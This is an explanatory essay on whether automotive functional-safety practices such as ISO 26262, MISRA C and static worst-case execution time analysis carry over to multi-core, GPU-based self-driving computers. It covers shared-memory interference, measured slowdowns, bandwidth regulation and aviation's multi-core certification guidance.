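# Why safety-critical embedded practices may not scale to the multi-core, GPU-based computers in self-driving cars

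## How safety-critical car software is built, and what a self-driving computer changes

Safety-critical embedded software is code that runs inside a machine and could injure someone if it failed. In a car, it runs on electronic control units, small computers that read sensors and control the brakes, steering, engine and airbags. Over about three decades, the car industry has settled on a way of building this software. Engineers keep the code small and restricted, fix in advance what runs when, choose a processor whose behaviour they can predict, and examine the program before it runs. Self-driving cars add another kind of computer, which runs neural networks and very large C++ programs on chips that combine many processor cores with a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor for massively parallel arithmetic. Researchers in real-time computing and functional safety have doubted for years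 that the older practices scale to this kind of computer.

### ISO 26262 in outline

The standard for the older practices is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). It covers the risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, but not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has failed. ISO adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial control electronics, because a factory can often keep its safety functions in a separate protection system, while a car's safety depends on the brake and steering controllers themselves.

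Work on a new system starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone and rate each on three scales: how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). A malfunction is rated ASIL D when it could kill someone in a very common driving situation and the driver could do little to prevent it. Moving one step down on any scale generally lowers the level by one. Below A is QM, for quality management, which calls for ordinary good engineering and no additional measures under the standard. When a car has no driver, the third scale does little to lower the level.

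In ISO's example, one hazard is that an airbag goes off for no reason, so the safety goal is that it fires only in a crash that calls for it. A redundant check that a collision is happening can help meet that goal. The hardware for this check can be two accelerometers at different angles and two separate firing circuits, both of which must close before the charge ignites.

Engineers derive requirements from the safety goal, first for the system, then for its hardware and software, and then for each software module. They draw this process as a V, with design going down one side and testing going up the other, and each level of design has a matching level of testing. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a software V in which integration tests check the architecture and verification tests check the software safety requirements. The process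 relies on engineers being able to specify what each module must do before anyone builds it.

ISO 26262 also distinguishes systematic faults from random hardware faults. Systematic faults are mistakes in design, development or manufacture, and a design mistake is present in every car built to that design. Random hardware faults occur during a car's life through ageing or chance defects (*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2024). According to ISO, an ASIL mainly sets requirements to guard against systematic faults, and adds probabilistic targets for random hardware failures. Engineers usually state these targets in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures per billion hours of operation.

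Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. For these faults, the standard relies on a rigorous development process. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states the principle that adequate rigour reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level, and counts 83 software methods in the standard that serve this end. The link between rigour and low risk rests on engineering judgement, and no test measures how much the rigour reduces the risk.

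Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, "highly" recommends that coding guidelines address low complexity, a restricted language subset and strong typing (strict rules on mixing kinds of data) at every level from A to D. It recommends, but not "highly", that they address concurrency, where several activities are in progress at once, and a footnote says this can arise without a multi-core chip. Developers may replace a listed method with another if they explain in writing how the replacement meets the same requirement. ISO confirmed this 2018 text in 2024 and has marked it for revision. A draft of Part 8 for the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL did not expect the finished edition before 2027.

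### A traditional control unit

A brake or drivetrain controller is built around a microcontroller, a chip that contains processor cores, memory and input/output. *AURIX™ TC4Dx microcontroller family* describes a current example from Infineon, which has six cores at 500 MHz, up to 20 megabytes of non-volatile memory and 10 megabytes of working memory. Each of the six cores runs in lockstep with a partner core that executes the same instructions, and a circuit compares the results. This exposes most random faults inside a core almost at once, but it misses a design error that both partners share. Other makers use similar protections. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that Andes Technology's D45-SE processor gained ASIL D certification in 2025 with lockstep cores, error-correcting memory and protection for the bus and the stack.

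*Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (Denzinger, Becker and Ulbrich, 2026) describes the software of such a unit, an industrial motion and drive controller, in unusual detail. The original data are commercially confidential, so the paper's figures are statistical abstractions of early design budgets. No application component needs more than 255 kilobytes of program memory or 29 kilobytes of working memory. About 28 per cent of the components are rated ASIL D and 41 per cent QM, so the most and least critical code run on the same unit.

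The code consists of short functions, called "runnables" in AUTOSAR, the industry's common software platform. Most run at fixed intervals, which in this controller range from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds. More than half of the application's runnables repeat every 5 or 10 milliseconds. Those that repeat every 5 milliseconds have time budgets of between 10 and 725 microseconds. Engineers group runnables into tasks and give each task a core and a fixed priority. A task runs until it finishes unless a higher-priority task interrupts it.

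This lets engineers calculate, before the car exists, whether each task will meet its deadline. Suppose a brake task needs 1 millisecond every 5, and a lower-priority diagnostic task on the same core needs 5 milliseconds every 10. In the worst case, both start together. The diagnostic task waits 1 millisecond, runs for 4, waits 1 more while the brake task runs again, and finishes 7 milliseconds after the start, well before its deadline at 10. The calculation needs each task's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take on the given hardware. If something on the chip could stretch the diagnostic task from 5 milliseconds to 9, three runs of the brake task would delay it, and it would finish at 12 milliseconds, missing its deadline.

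Engineers similarly reserve all the memory a program needs when they build it. The program requests no more while it runs, so it has no pool of free memory that could run out or break into pieces too small to use.

Safety-critical car software is usually written in C, which gives close control of hardware but leaves hundreds of behaviours not fully defined. MISRA C, a set of coding rules, restricts programmers to a safer subset of the language. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) traces the rules to a need the car industry expressed in 1994. The first edition followed in 1998 and merged in-house rules from Ford and Land Rover. The version described in the paper has 175 guidelines. One forbids reading a local variable before the program has set it, because the C standard places no limits on what happens if it does.

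Bagnara and colleagues stress that MISRA C is meant to prevent errors by keeping programmers away from error-prone constructs, not to find bugs in finished code. Code must obey every "mandatory" guideline, but a team may depart from a "required" one if it justifies this in writing.

Tools check much of this by static analysis, which examines code without running it to find errors or prove properties. Unlike a test, which covers only the runs someone thought to try, a sound static analysis (one that never misses an error of the kind it looks for) covers every possible run. But it can also raise false alarms, and for some MISRA rules no algorithm can determine compliance for every program. Testing the finished vehicle does not replace the work on the code. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) cites the safety researchers Koopman and Wagner for the view that system-level testing alone cannot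 ensure the safety of a self-driving car.

Accounts that describe software in this tradition as "single-threaded", with one small loop on one small processor, are badly out of date. In *Real Time Challenges in Engine Control Systems*, Claraz (2019) reports that a typical engine-control project at the supplier Vitesco has 120 tasks, 1,500 runnables and 16,000 C functions, spread over several cores. Some tasks run at set times, while others are triggered by the angle of the crankshaft and so run more often as engine speed rises. One combustion cycle lasts 200 milliseconds at 600 revolutions per minute and 20 milliseconds at 6,000. In one example, the total load on three cores grew from 140 to 210 per cent of a single core's capacity between 2015 and 2018. The controller that Denzinger and colleagues describe has about 6,000 runnables in its system software alone.

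So "single-threaded" is best read as shorthand for "statically scheduled and analysable". Even that description slightly overstates the rigour of current practice, because Denzinger and colleagues write that teams begin with conservative time budgets and tighten them later with measurements, which fall short of proof. Their model also leaves out interference, the delay that one program causes another by using the same cache, memory or interconnect. They assume that the configuration prevents it or that generous budgets absorb it, which is reasonable on a microcontroller with dedicated memory for each core.

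### The self-driving computer

A driving program has to turn raw sensor data into steering and braking many times a second. Cruise's *AV Compute*, a 2023 account from a robotaxi company that General Motors has since wound up, sets out the usual steps:

- Cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar deliver data.
- Perception builds a model of the scene, and tracking follows each object from frame to frame.
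- Prediction estimates where the objects will go next.
- Localization fixes the car's own position on a map, and a separate step finds the free road.
- Planning chooses a path.
- Control converts the path into drive commands.

Neural networks were first used in this chain for perception and are now used in most of the other steps. NVIDIA, whose chips many developers use, writes in its safety report on autonomous vehicles that its driving software runs more than 20 networks at once. The company also describes a newer design, end-to-end driving, in which one large learned model turns sensor data into a trajectory. Such a model has no internal boundary between perception and planning, so a team cannot state a requirement there and test against it.

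A self-driving computer's workload is also less regular than that of a brake controller, which runs its tasks at intervals set by its designers. In Cruise's measurements, the time from sensor to command varied widely within a single scenario, mainly with the complexity of the scene, such as the number of objects to track. A slow computation can also slow others that compete with it for the same hardware.

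A self-driving computer needs a GPU because its neural networks require so much arithmetic. Suppose a camera produces 30 frames a second of about 8 million pixels each, and the first layer of a network applies 32 small filters at every pixel, each three pixels square and covering three colours. Each filter needs 27 multiplications per pixel, so this one layer needs about 207 billion multiplications a second for one camera. The six cores of the Infineon microcontroller together provide 3 billion clock cycles a second. The work suits a GPU very well because the multiplications hardly depend on one another. An ordinary processor core uses much of its circuitry to get through one stream of instructions quickly, while a GPU uses it for thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data.

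A car's GPU is usually part of a system-on-chip, which combines it with processor cores and other accelerators that usually share main memory. NVIDIA rates its DRIVE AGX Thor, offered for 2025 car models, at a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers. Its predecessor, Orin, reaches 254 trillion. The filter layer above would use less than 0.05 per cent of Thor's peak, which leaves room for deep networks and a dozen cameras. NVIDIA also intends Thor to run the car's infotainment, so entertainment and driving software can share hardware. Data centres have had this kind of capacity for years, but Cruise points out that a car has to fit it within a vehicle's limits on power and cost, and with safety features that data-centre hardware lacks.

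Programmers write for these GPUs in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform and extension of C++. A CUDA program has two parts, often in the same source file. Host code runs on the ordinary processor cores, where it sets aside memory, supplies the input, launches the work and collects the result. Device code runs on the GPU. Its entry point is the GPU kernel, a function that many threads execute at once (unrelated to an operating system kernel). In a kernel that brightens an image, each thread uses its index to compute which pixel to process, so a single launch can cover millions of pixels.

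The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the GPU's hardware decides where and when each block runs. After launching work on the GPU, the host code normally keeps running and has to wait explicitly before it uses the result. Even a component that appears to run entirely on the GPU therefore needs a small part on the processor cores to trigger it, as *A Two-Layer Component-Based Allocation for Embedded Systems with GPUs* (2019) notes. A priority-based schedule for the cores covers only that part of the component.

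### The argument in premises

The case against carrying the old practices over has no single canonical statement. Its parts lie scattered through the real-time and functional-safety literature. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, in *Safety-Related Challenges and Opportunities for GPUs in the Automotive Domain*, come close to the core of it: GPUs deliver the performance that autonomous driving needs, but they build on designs for the mainstream market and may lack basic properties that automotive safety rules require. A survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *GPU devices for safety-critical systems*, sorts the research on certifying GPUs into random hardware failures, systematic failures and independence of execution, that is, keeping programs that share a GPU from disturbing one another. Assembled from such pieces, the argument runs:

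1. The established methods give trustworthy evidence only for code and hardware simple enough to analyse.
2. The driving task needs performance that, within a car's limits on power and cost, only complex hardware gives: many cores, a GPU and shared memory.
3. The software on that hardware is itself safety-critical, so the evidence has to cover it.
4. Therefore the methods do not carry over unchanged.

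The conclusion that a method cannot be used unchanged follows only if the hardware is too complex for that particular method. A chip can be too complex for a timing analysis without affecting a coding rule. Even if existing methods do have to change, it doesn't follow that nobody can make such a computer safe.

Critics who think the methods can be adapted reject the first premise as too strict. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* assesses the standard's software requirements and adapts them for machine learning. ISO permits substitute methods, which gives these critics a formal basis for adapting the standard. They can also cite NVIDIA's report that the inspection body TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's DriveOS 6.0 operating system to ASIL D, and found that the Orin chip meets ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random ones. This is evidence that disciplined development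 can work for a very large chip. However, the lower grade for random faults suggests that protection against hardware failure has been harder to transfer, and the operating system's certificate does not cover the driving program that runs on it.

Others deny that everything on the big chip needs this kind of evidence. If a small, conventional unit can catch dangerous commands, the old methods need only cover that unit, and the third premise fails. The industry still builds classic controllers into its new computers. *Infineon, Qualcomm sign agreement for central vehicle computers* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the two companies will jointly develop a subsystem built around a microcontroller for Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride car computers. Whether a small unit is enough depends on the information it has. It can easily reject a steering angle that would roll the car over, but to detect that the planner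 has missed a pedestrian, it needs some independent view of the road.

Other critics hold that the old methods were never sufficient for driving, on any hardware. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites Riccardo Mariani, then Intel's chief functional safety technologist for connected devices, for the view that the existing functional-safety standard could not ensure the safety of autonomous vehicles. A perception network can overlook a cyclist while every transistor and every line of code works as designed, and ISO 26262 does not cover that kind of failure. This gap has since led to newer standards, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes both, and describes ISO 26262 as still the baseline for production vehicles. These critics can accept all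 four steps of the argument, but they reject the hope that often accompanies it, that a driving computer would be safe if the old methods could be applied to it.

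## Bounding execution time when processor cores share memory

The schedule for the brake and diagnostic tasks in the previous section relied on a known worst-case execution time (WCET) for each task. Testing alone can't establish the WCET, because the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible. Static WCET analysis instead computes an upper bound from the program's machine code and a model of the processor. This method is mature enough for single cores that Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues surveyed several commercial tools in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*. But the method assumes that a task's execution time depends only on the task and its processor, which is false when other cores use the same memory.

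### From machine code to a time bound

*Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2007) describes the stages of such a tool. The tool first reconstructs the control-flow graph from the machine code. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that always execute together, and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. It then works out the range of values each register can hold and the memory addresses each instruction can access.

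The tool derives a bound for each loop from the value ranges. In an example from *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023), a loop repeats while a variable x is less than 5. If x starts at zero or above and rises on every pass, the test at the top can execute at most six times, five times to let the loop continue and once to end it. *LLTA* (2026), which describes an open-source analyser, points out that a single loop without a bound leaves the whole program without one. If the tool can't find a bound, an engineer has to supply one.

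The tool then accounts for the hardware. How long a block takes depends heavily on the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. A read that finds its data there (a hit) takes a few cycles, while one that doesn't (a miss) may take hundreds. The tool can't follow every possible run, so it uses abstract interpretation, which tracks a simplified state that covers all the real ones. At each point in the program, it records which data must be in the cache, whichever path the program took to get there. If only one of two branches reads a calibration table, the tool can't assume the table is in the cache after the branches rejoin. A similar analysis covers the pipeline, in which the processor overlaps the execution of several instructions. Together, the two analyses give each block a worst-case execution time in cycles.

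The last stage finds the most expensive path without listing the paths one by one. If block i costs cᵢ cycles and executes xᵢ times, the tool looks for the counts that maximise

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

under constraints that every real run obeys. Execution must leave each block as often as it enters it, and a loop can repeat no more often than its bound allows for each time the program enters it. *A Unified Framework for Quantitative Cache Analysis* (2025) writes these constraints out in full, with costs on the edges of the graph instead of the blocks. The result is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that off-the-shelf solvers handle.

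For example, a loop might make at most 100 passes. Its test takes 2 cycles and runs up to 101 times. Each pass then goes through either a slow block of 30 cycles or a fast one of 12. The solver assumes that all 100 passes go through the slow block, which gives a bound of 101 × 2 + 100 × 30 = 3,202 cycles. If the program's logic allows the slow block only on every tenth pass, the true maximum is 202 + 10 × 30 + 90 × 12 = 1,582 cycles, about half the bound. *How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (2014) traces this weakness to the constraints, which mostly describe the shape of the graph and capture little of the program's logic. The bound is still safe, and analysts can lower it by adding constraints that rule out impossible paths.

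### When a faster step makes the run longer

Assuming a cache miss wherever the tool can't prove a hit simplifies the hardware analysis, but on some processors it gives a wrong answer because of timing anomalies, in which a locally faster event lengthens the whole run. These anomalies arise mainly on processors that execute instructions out of order, starting whichever one is ready.

Suppose a load instruction delivers its value after 1 cycle on a cache hit and after 5 on a miss. Instruction B needs that value and then occupies the multiplier for 3 cycles. Instruction C doesn't need the value, becomes ready at cycle 2, and also occupies the multiplier for 3 cycles. Instruction D uses C's result and takes 6 cycles on another unit.

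After a hit, B starts using the multiplier at cycle 1, so C waits until cycle 4 and finishes at 7, and D finishes at 13. After a miss, C uses the multiplier first and finishes at 5, B finishes at 8, and D finishes at 11. The hit saves 4 cycles on the load but makes the whole sequence 2 cycles longer.

An analyst who assumed the miss would report 11 cycles, which is too low. To be safe, the tool has to analyse both cases wherever it can't rule one out, and the number of cases grows quickly. Timing anomalies also undermine the practice of analysing a task alone and adding a margin for delays, because a 150-nanosecond delay at one instruction can lengthen the program's execution time by more than that.

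### Why single-core bounds add up to a schedule

*Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* (2025) separates timing verification into a code level, which yields the WCET, and a scheduling level, which yields the worst-case response time, the longest a task can take to finish once its neighbours on the core have had their turns. The response time R of a task satisfies

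R = C + the sum, over all higher-priority tasks j, of ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

where C is the task's own WCET, Tⱼ is the interval at which task j repeats, Cⱼ is that task's WCET, and the brackets round up to a whole number of runs. For the diagnostic task, the formula gives the same 7 milliseconds as in the previous section. Starting from the task's own 5 milliseconds, one brake run raises the estimate to 6. Two brake runs start within 6 milliseconds, which raises it to 7, and there it settles.

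This works because each C is a fixed number. On one core, another task can delay the diagnostic task only by taking the core, which the formula counts, or by displacing some of its data from the cache, which an analyst can bound separately. One team can therefore compute its bound without seeing another team's code.

With shared memory, C depends on what the other cores are doing. A new version of a map display on one core can slow the brake task on another, even if the brake code is unchanged, and no choice of priorities prevents this. Kim (2016), in *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms*, wrote that existing theory and operating systems could achieve predictable timing only on single-core platforms, and cited slowdowns of up to 12 times on ordinary quad-core chips. That claim about single-core platforms was somewhat too strong for cars, whose multi-core engine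 controllers avoid much of the problem by giving each core its own memory.

### What the cores share

Aviation regulators use the term "interference channel" for any property of a computing platform that may cause interference between programs. A multi-core chip with ordinary memory has at least four such channels.

The most familiar shared resource is the last-level cache. Each core usually has a small private cache, and all cores share a larger one, where a program on one core can displace another's data. VanderLeest and Thompson (2020), in *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics*, warn that developers who test a program alone may wrongly conclude that contention for main memory can't affect it. During the test, the program may fit entirely in the shared cache and never use main memory, but it will have to once other cores displace its data. Other cores can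 also affect what a core keeps in its private cache. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled a Raspberry Pi 4, whose shared cache keeps a copy of everything in the private ones. When another core forces data out of the shared cache, the private cache may lose its copy too.

The buffers inside the shared cache are a less visible source of delay. When a read misses, the cache records it in one of a few slots, called miss-status holding registers, and keeps serving other requests while the data arrives. A writeback buffer holds modified data on its way to memory. Bechtel and Yun (2019) explain in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* that when either the registers or the writeback buffer fill up, the cache accepts no requests from any core until slots are free again,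 even requests for data it already holds. A hit that normally takes a few cycles can then take hundreds.

The main memory, or DRAM, sits behind the cache and consists of banks that can work in parallel. Each bank is a grid of cells with only one row open at a time. Reading from a different row requires closing the open row and opening the new one, which takes 45 to 65 nanoseconds. This delay has hardly changed over several generations of memory. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) use it in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* to derive the bandwidth that a chip can guarantee. If every request goes to a new row of the same bank, the memory delivers 64 bytes every 60 nanoseconds, or about 1.07 gigabytes a second. They measured 1.04 gigabytes a second in this worst case on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin AGX, an embedded computer from the same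 chip family as the Orin used in cars. Its advertised peak is 204.8 gigabytes a second. Newer memory is faster mostly because it has more banks, which doesn't speed up requests that all go to the same bank.

The memory controller also adds delays. It usually reorders requests to raise total throughput, and it sends writes in batches, so a read can wait behind a whole batch.

An interconnect carries requests between cores, caches, memory and devices, and sets the order in which they are served. *Do Your Cores Play Nicely?* (Iorga, Sorensen and Donaldson, 2018) distinguishes interconnects that give each component fixed time slots from those that settle each conflict as it arises, for example first come, first served. Fixed slots make the longest wait easy to calculate but leave capacity unused when a component has nothing to send. In a self-driving car's computer, the GPU usually competes with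 the cores for the same memory, and there is also contention inside the GPU.

### An illustrative bound, and why it is hard to use

Suppose a task takes 10 milliseconds when it runs alone and makes 100,000 accesses to main memory. Three other cores share the memory, and each can delay an access by 50 nanoseconds. Every access may then wait 150 nanoseconds, which adds up to 15 milliseconds over the whole task and raises the bound on its execution time from 10 to 25 milliseconds.

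This bound is safe as long as 50 nanoseconds is the true maximum, the memory serves the cores in turn so that each of the others gets ahead only once per access, and the core has no timing anomalies that would magnify the waits.

This bound is also likely to be far too high, because it assumes that all three other cores have a request ahead of the task's at every one of its 100,000 accesses. If the other cores make only 60,000 accesses in total while the task runs, they can delay it by at most 3 milliseconds, for a total of 13 milliseconds. Kim's dissertation bounds the delay using both the task's own requests and those of the other cores. The second method needs a reliable limit on every other program's memory accesses, and that limit changes whenever someone updates one of those programs.

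A loose bound wastes hardware that engineers bought for its speed. If the task repeats every 20 milliseconds, it needs half a core when it runs alone, but with a budget of 25 milliseconds it doesn't fit on one core. If every task on the four cores needs a budget 2.5 times its time alone, the chip can guarantee only as much work as 1.6 undisturbed cores. With 200,000 accesses instead of 100,000, the task's budget would be 40 milliseconds, four times its time alone. If every task needed that ratio, the four cores could guarantee no more work than one undisturbed core.

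Undocumented hardware makes even this bound hard to establish. Sullivan and colleagues had to infer which addresses on the Jetson Orin share a memory bank by timing pairs of accesses and looking for the slow ones. They found that each of eight bits in the bank number combines seven to nine bits of the address. They found no public data on the memory's organisation and timing, so they used estimates for this machine. VanderLeest and Thompson add that processors can contain undocumented resources and that manuals contain errors. They consider the combined behaviour of hardware, operating system and programs almost impossible to model, and favour measurement on the real chip. They work for Rapita Systems, however, which sells tools for such measurement.

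Researchers are still working on static analysis. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) includes interference between cores in a shared cache in its WCET estimates for small benchmarks, such as a binary search, an insertion sort and signal filters. These programs are far smaller than a perception module, and the shared cache is only one of the channels through which cores interfere with each other.

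### How large the delays can be

Bechtel and Yun measured how much an attacker could slow a program on one core by running programs on the others. Their best-known result comes from a Raspberry Pi 3, which has four Cortex-A53 cores at 1.2 gigahertz and 512 kilobytes of shared cache. A "victim" program on one core repeatedly read an array small enough to stay in the shared cache, while "attacker" programs on the other three cores wrote to arrays too large to fit in it. The victim took up to 346 times as long as it did alone.

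The size of the effect was surprising because the Cortex-A53 executes instructions in order, and researchers had thought such simple cores less vulnerable. Attackers that only read memory had little effect on it. Bechtel and Yun suspected that the writeback buffer was the cause, so they simulated a cache with enough miss slots that it could not run out. The slowdown remained. It grew more than fourfold when they turned on the prefetchers, which fetch data before the program requests it, and shrank when they enlarged the writeback buffer.

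The 346-fold slowdown came from a program written to do the most harm, so it doesn't predict how much ordinary car software, such as a route planner or a music player, would slow programs on other cores. But some of the programs slowed on the same board were more realistic. A set of computer-vision programs slowed by up to 81 times, and control-style benchmarks with smaller data by up to 5.4 times. The older Cortex-A7 showed no significant slowdown under the write attack, so a safety margin measured on one chip may not hold on another, even when their cores look similar. Bechtel and Yun (2020) strengthened the attacks in a follow-up, *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, and ran them on two embedded platforms with out-of-order cores.

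Total memory traffic is a poor predictor of how much cores will slow each other down. Sullivan and colleagues had three cores of a Raspberry Pi 5 write to a single memory bank, which slowed a program on the fourth core by a factor of 88 even though the three cores wrote less than 440 megabytes a second. Of the access patterns tested, reading from all banks used the most bandwidth but slowed the program the least. A task with requests waiting at eight banks can continue only after the slowest bank responds, so congestion at one bank is enough to delay it.

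Tests of this kind can also miss the worst case by a wide margin. Iorga and colleagues ran a simple program that adds two arrays on one core of a Raspberry Pi 3, with competing programs on the other three. When they set the competing programs' parameters by hand, using the known size and layout of the cache, the array program took 1.14 times as long. When they let a search algorithm tune the same parameters for two hours, it took 10.08 times as long. The settings that caused this slowdown didn't correspond to any feature of the chip that they knew of.

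VanderLeest and Thompson built their method for certifying avionics on similar stress programs. They first run one such program alone on a core, then run it with copies on the other cores, to see whether an interference channel exists. On an NXP T2080 processor, the timing of a program that stresses main memory changed visibly when three copies ran on the other cores. The paper shows this in a histogram but gives no slowdown factor. They then measure how heavily the real application uses each resource and run the application alongside stress programs for the resources that matter. In one customer project, a stress program for the shared cache stalled the entire operating system on an eight-core chip.

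Those who treat the time measured under stress as an upper bound assume that no real application could interfere more than the stress program does. Iorga and colleagues describe such measurements as lower bounds on the worst-case execution time (WCET). Their results support this, because the hand-tuned stress programs they compared against looked reasonable but missed most of the slowdown. A measured time can be treated as an upper bound only if someone shows that nothing on the chip could slow the program more.

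The method also relies on hardware counters that record events such as cache misses. VanderLeest and Thompson report that these often count wrongly or not at all, so engineers have to test them first. The method examines only one channel at a time, and they leave a general rule for combining the channels' effects to future work. If one resource adds 5 per cent to the WCET and another adds 7, a margin of 7 per cent is right when the cores reach the two by fully separate routes, but the margin may be 12 per cent or more if both lie behind the same bus.

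### Repairs and what they cost

Engineers can also restrict what the cores do to each other, so that the bound comes down.

Cache partitioning reserves part of the shared cache for each core. The operating system can do this without special hardware by choosing memory addresses that map to different parts of the cache, a technique called page colouring. Partitioning stops other cores from displacing a task's data, but it leaves each core with less cache and does not divide the buffers. When Bechtel and Yun partitioned the cache of the Raspberry Pi 3, the victim's miss rate under attack fell from 20.25 to 0.32 per cent, but the victim still slowed down about as much as before. Seven of eight realistic benchmarks did slightly or markedly worse with partitioning than without.

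Memory-bandwidth regulation limits how fast each core may use memory. The standard example is MemGuard, an addition to the Linux kernel that tracks each core's cache misses with a hardware counter. If a core exceeds its budget within a period, typically 1 millisecond, MemGuard stalls the core until the next period begins. Bechtel and Yun extended MemGuard to count writes separately, because writes cause most of the slowdown. Limiting each attacking core to 100 megabytes of writes a second reduced the slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 3 from 345 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 megabytes a second reduced it to 1.2 times. Most ordinary programs on the regulated cores barely slowed down.

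A budget also helps the analyst because it caps the number of competing requests. Suppose, in the example above, that each of the other three cores may make 500 accesses per millisecond. They can then delay the task by at most 75 microseconds in each millisecond, and its bound drops from 25 milliseconds to about 11. But 500 accesses of 64 bytes per millisecond is only 32 megabytes per second per core, far too little for a core that handles camera images.

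Sullivan and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated four-core chip. To keep a protected program's running time within about 10 per cent of what it was when run alone, they had to limit the other three cores to 53 megabytes a second, around 4 per cent of what a single memory bank can deliver. The limit has to be this low because a conventional regulator doesn't distinguish traffic spread over many banks from traffic aimed at one. Their solution is a hardware regulator with a separate budget for each bank. It gave nearly the same protection, and ordinary programs on the regulated cores ran 5.74 times as fast on average as under the conventional limit. It enlarged the chip by less than half a per cent and lowered its maximum clock speed by 3 per cent. No car computer has it yet, and Intel's and Arm's existing schemes for sharing memory bandwidth have no per-bank control. Arm's is still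 in early adoption, and earlier work found Intel's too weak for real-time guarantees even at its strictest setting.

A more thorough fix splits each task into memory phases and compute phases. In a memory phase, the task copies everything it needs into its core's private memory, and in the compute phase it uses only that copy. The scheduler lets only one core at a time into a memory phase, so tasks wait their turn for shared memory instead of contending for it, and schedule calculations can account for the wait. Programmers have to restructure the code, cut the data into pieces that fit in private memory, and know in advance which data each piece will need. This works well for image filters, but not for a tracker that follows pointers through a list whose length depends on how many objects are in view.

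The simplest fix is to switch off all cores but one, which makes single-core analysis valid again but leaves most of the chip unused. For years this was a common way to get multi-core processors into aircraft. In September 2024, ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024) reported the first US approval under a technical standard order for a unit with all cores in use, a cockpit display. Collins Aerospace said the unit had 75 per cent more capability than a single-core processor. That gain is useful but modest for the number of cores added, and a self-driving car's computer can't give up as much performance as a cockpit display can.

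### What aviation requires of multi-core systems

Aviation authorities have published what a developer has to show before using several cores at once. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators' specialists, issued a position paper in 2014 and revised it in 2016 as CAST-32A. CAST said the paper was not official policy, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the paper's objectives official guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022). The US Federal Aviation Administration followed with AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Neither agency's document is binding, and developers may propose another approach, though in Europe it has to give an equivalent level of safety.

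The guidance applies when two or more cores are active and any of the software has one of the three strictest of aviation's five assurance levels. For the top two levels, developers have to:

- document the settings of the processor, such as which cores are active, how they share cache and memory, and whether energy-saving features can change their speed
- identify the interference channels and verify that the chosen countermeasures work
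- show that the software's total demand for shared resources stays within what the chip can supply, in the worst case
- verify that every program works correctly and has time to finish with all the software running on the final hardware
- test the flow of data and control between programs, including those on different cores
- detect and contain failures inside the processor, if necessary with an independent "safety net" outside it

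How much testing is needed to bound execution time depends on partitioning. A developer who shows that no program can exceed its share of time or other resources, whatever runs on the other cores, can determine each program's worst-case execution time (WCET) separately, which is what made single-core schedules work. If programs can still interfere with each other, the developer has to determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by test with all programs running together. The FAA considers simulation less likely to expose errors than tests on the real chip, because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary.

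The guidance leaves out some features that a driving computer may well use. It assumes that programs stay on the cores they were assigned at start-up, and developers who let the operating system move them must justify this separately. It doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs several instruction streams at once. Lockstep cores are exempt, and so are GPUs controlled by another core if they connect only through conventional data buses. A GPU that shares main memory with the cores, as in most systems-on-chip for cars, doesn't seem to be exempt.

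The guidance also does not specify how to find the channels or reduce the delays. Khelassi and colleagues propose a methodology that combines tools for both. A formal model of the chip, built with a method called PHYLOG, lists pairs of memory operations that could interfere, and small test programs check each prediction. A machine-learning model estimates which parts of a program are most sensitive to interference, and a compiler merges small parallel tasks so that they displace each other's data less often. Developers then measure how much the programs in each pair slow each other and record the results in a table. Linux control groups, a kernel feature for limiting groups of programs, keep the worst pairs from running at the same time.

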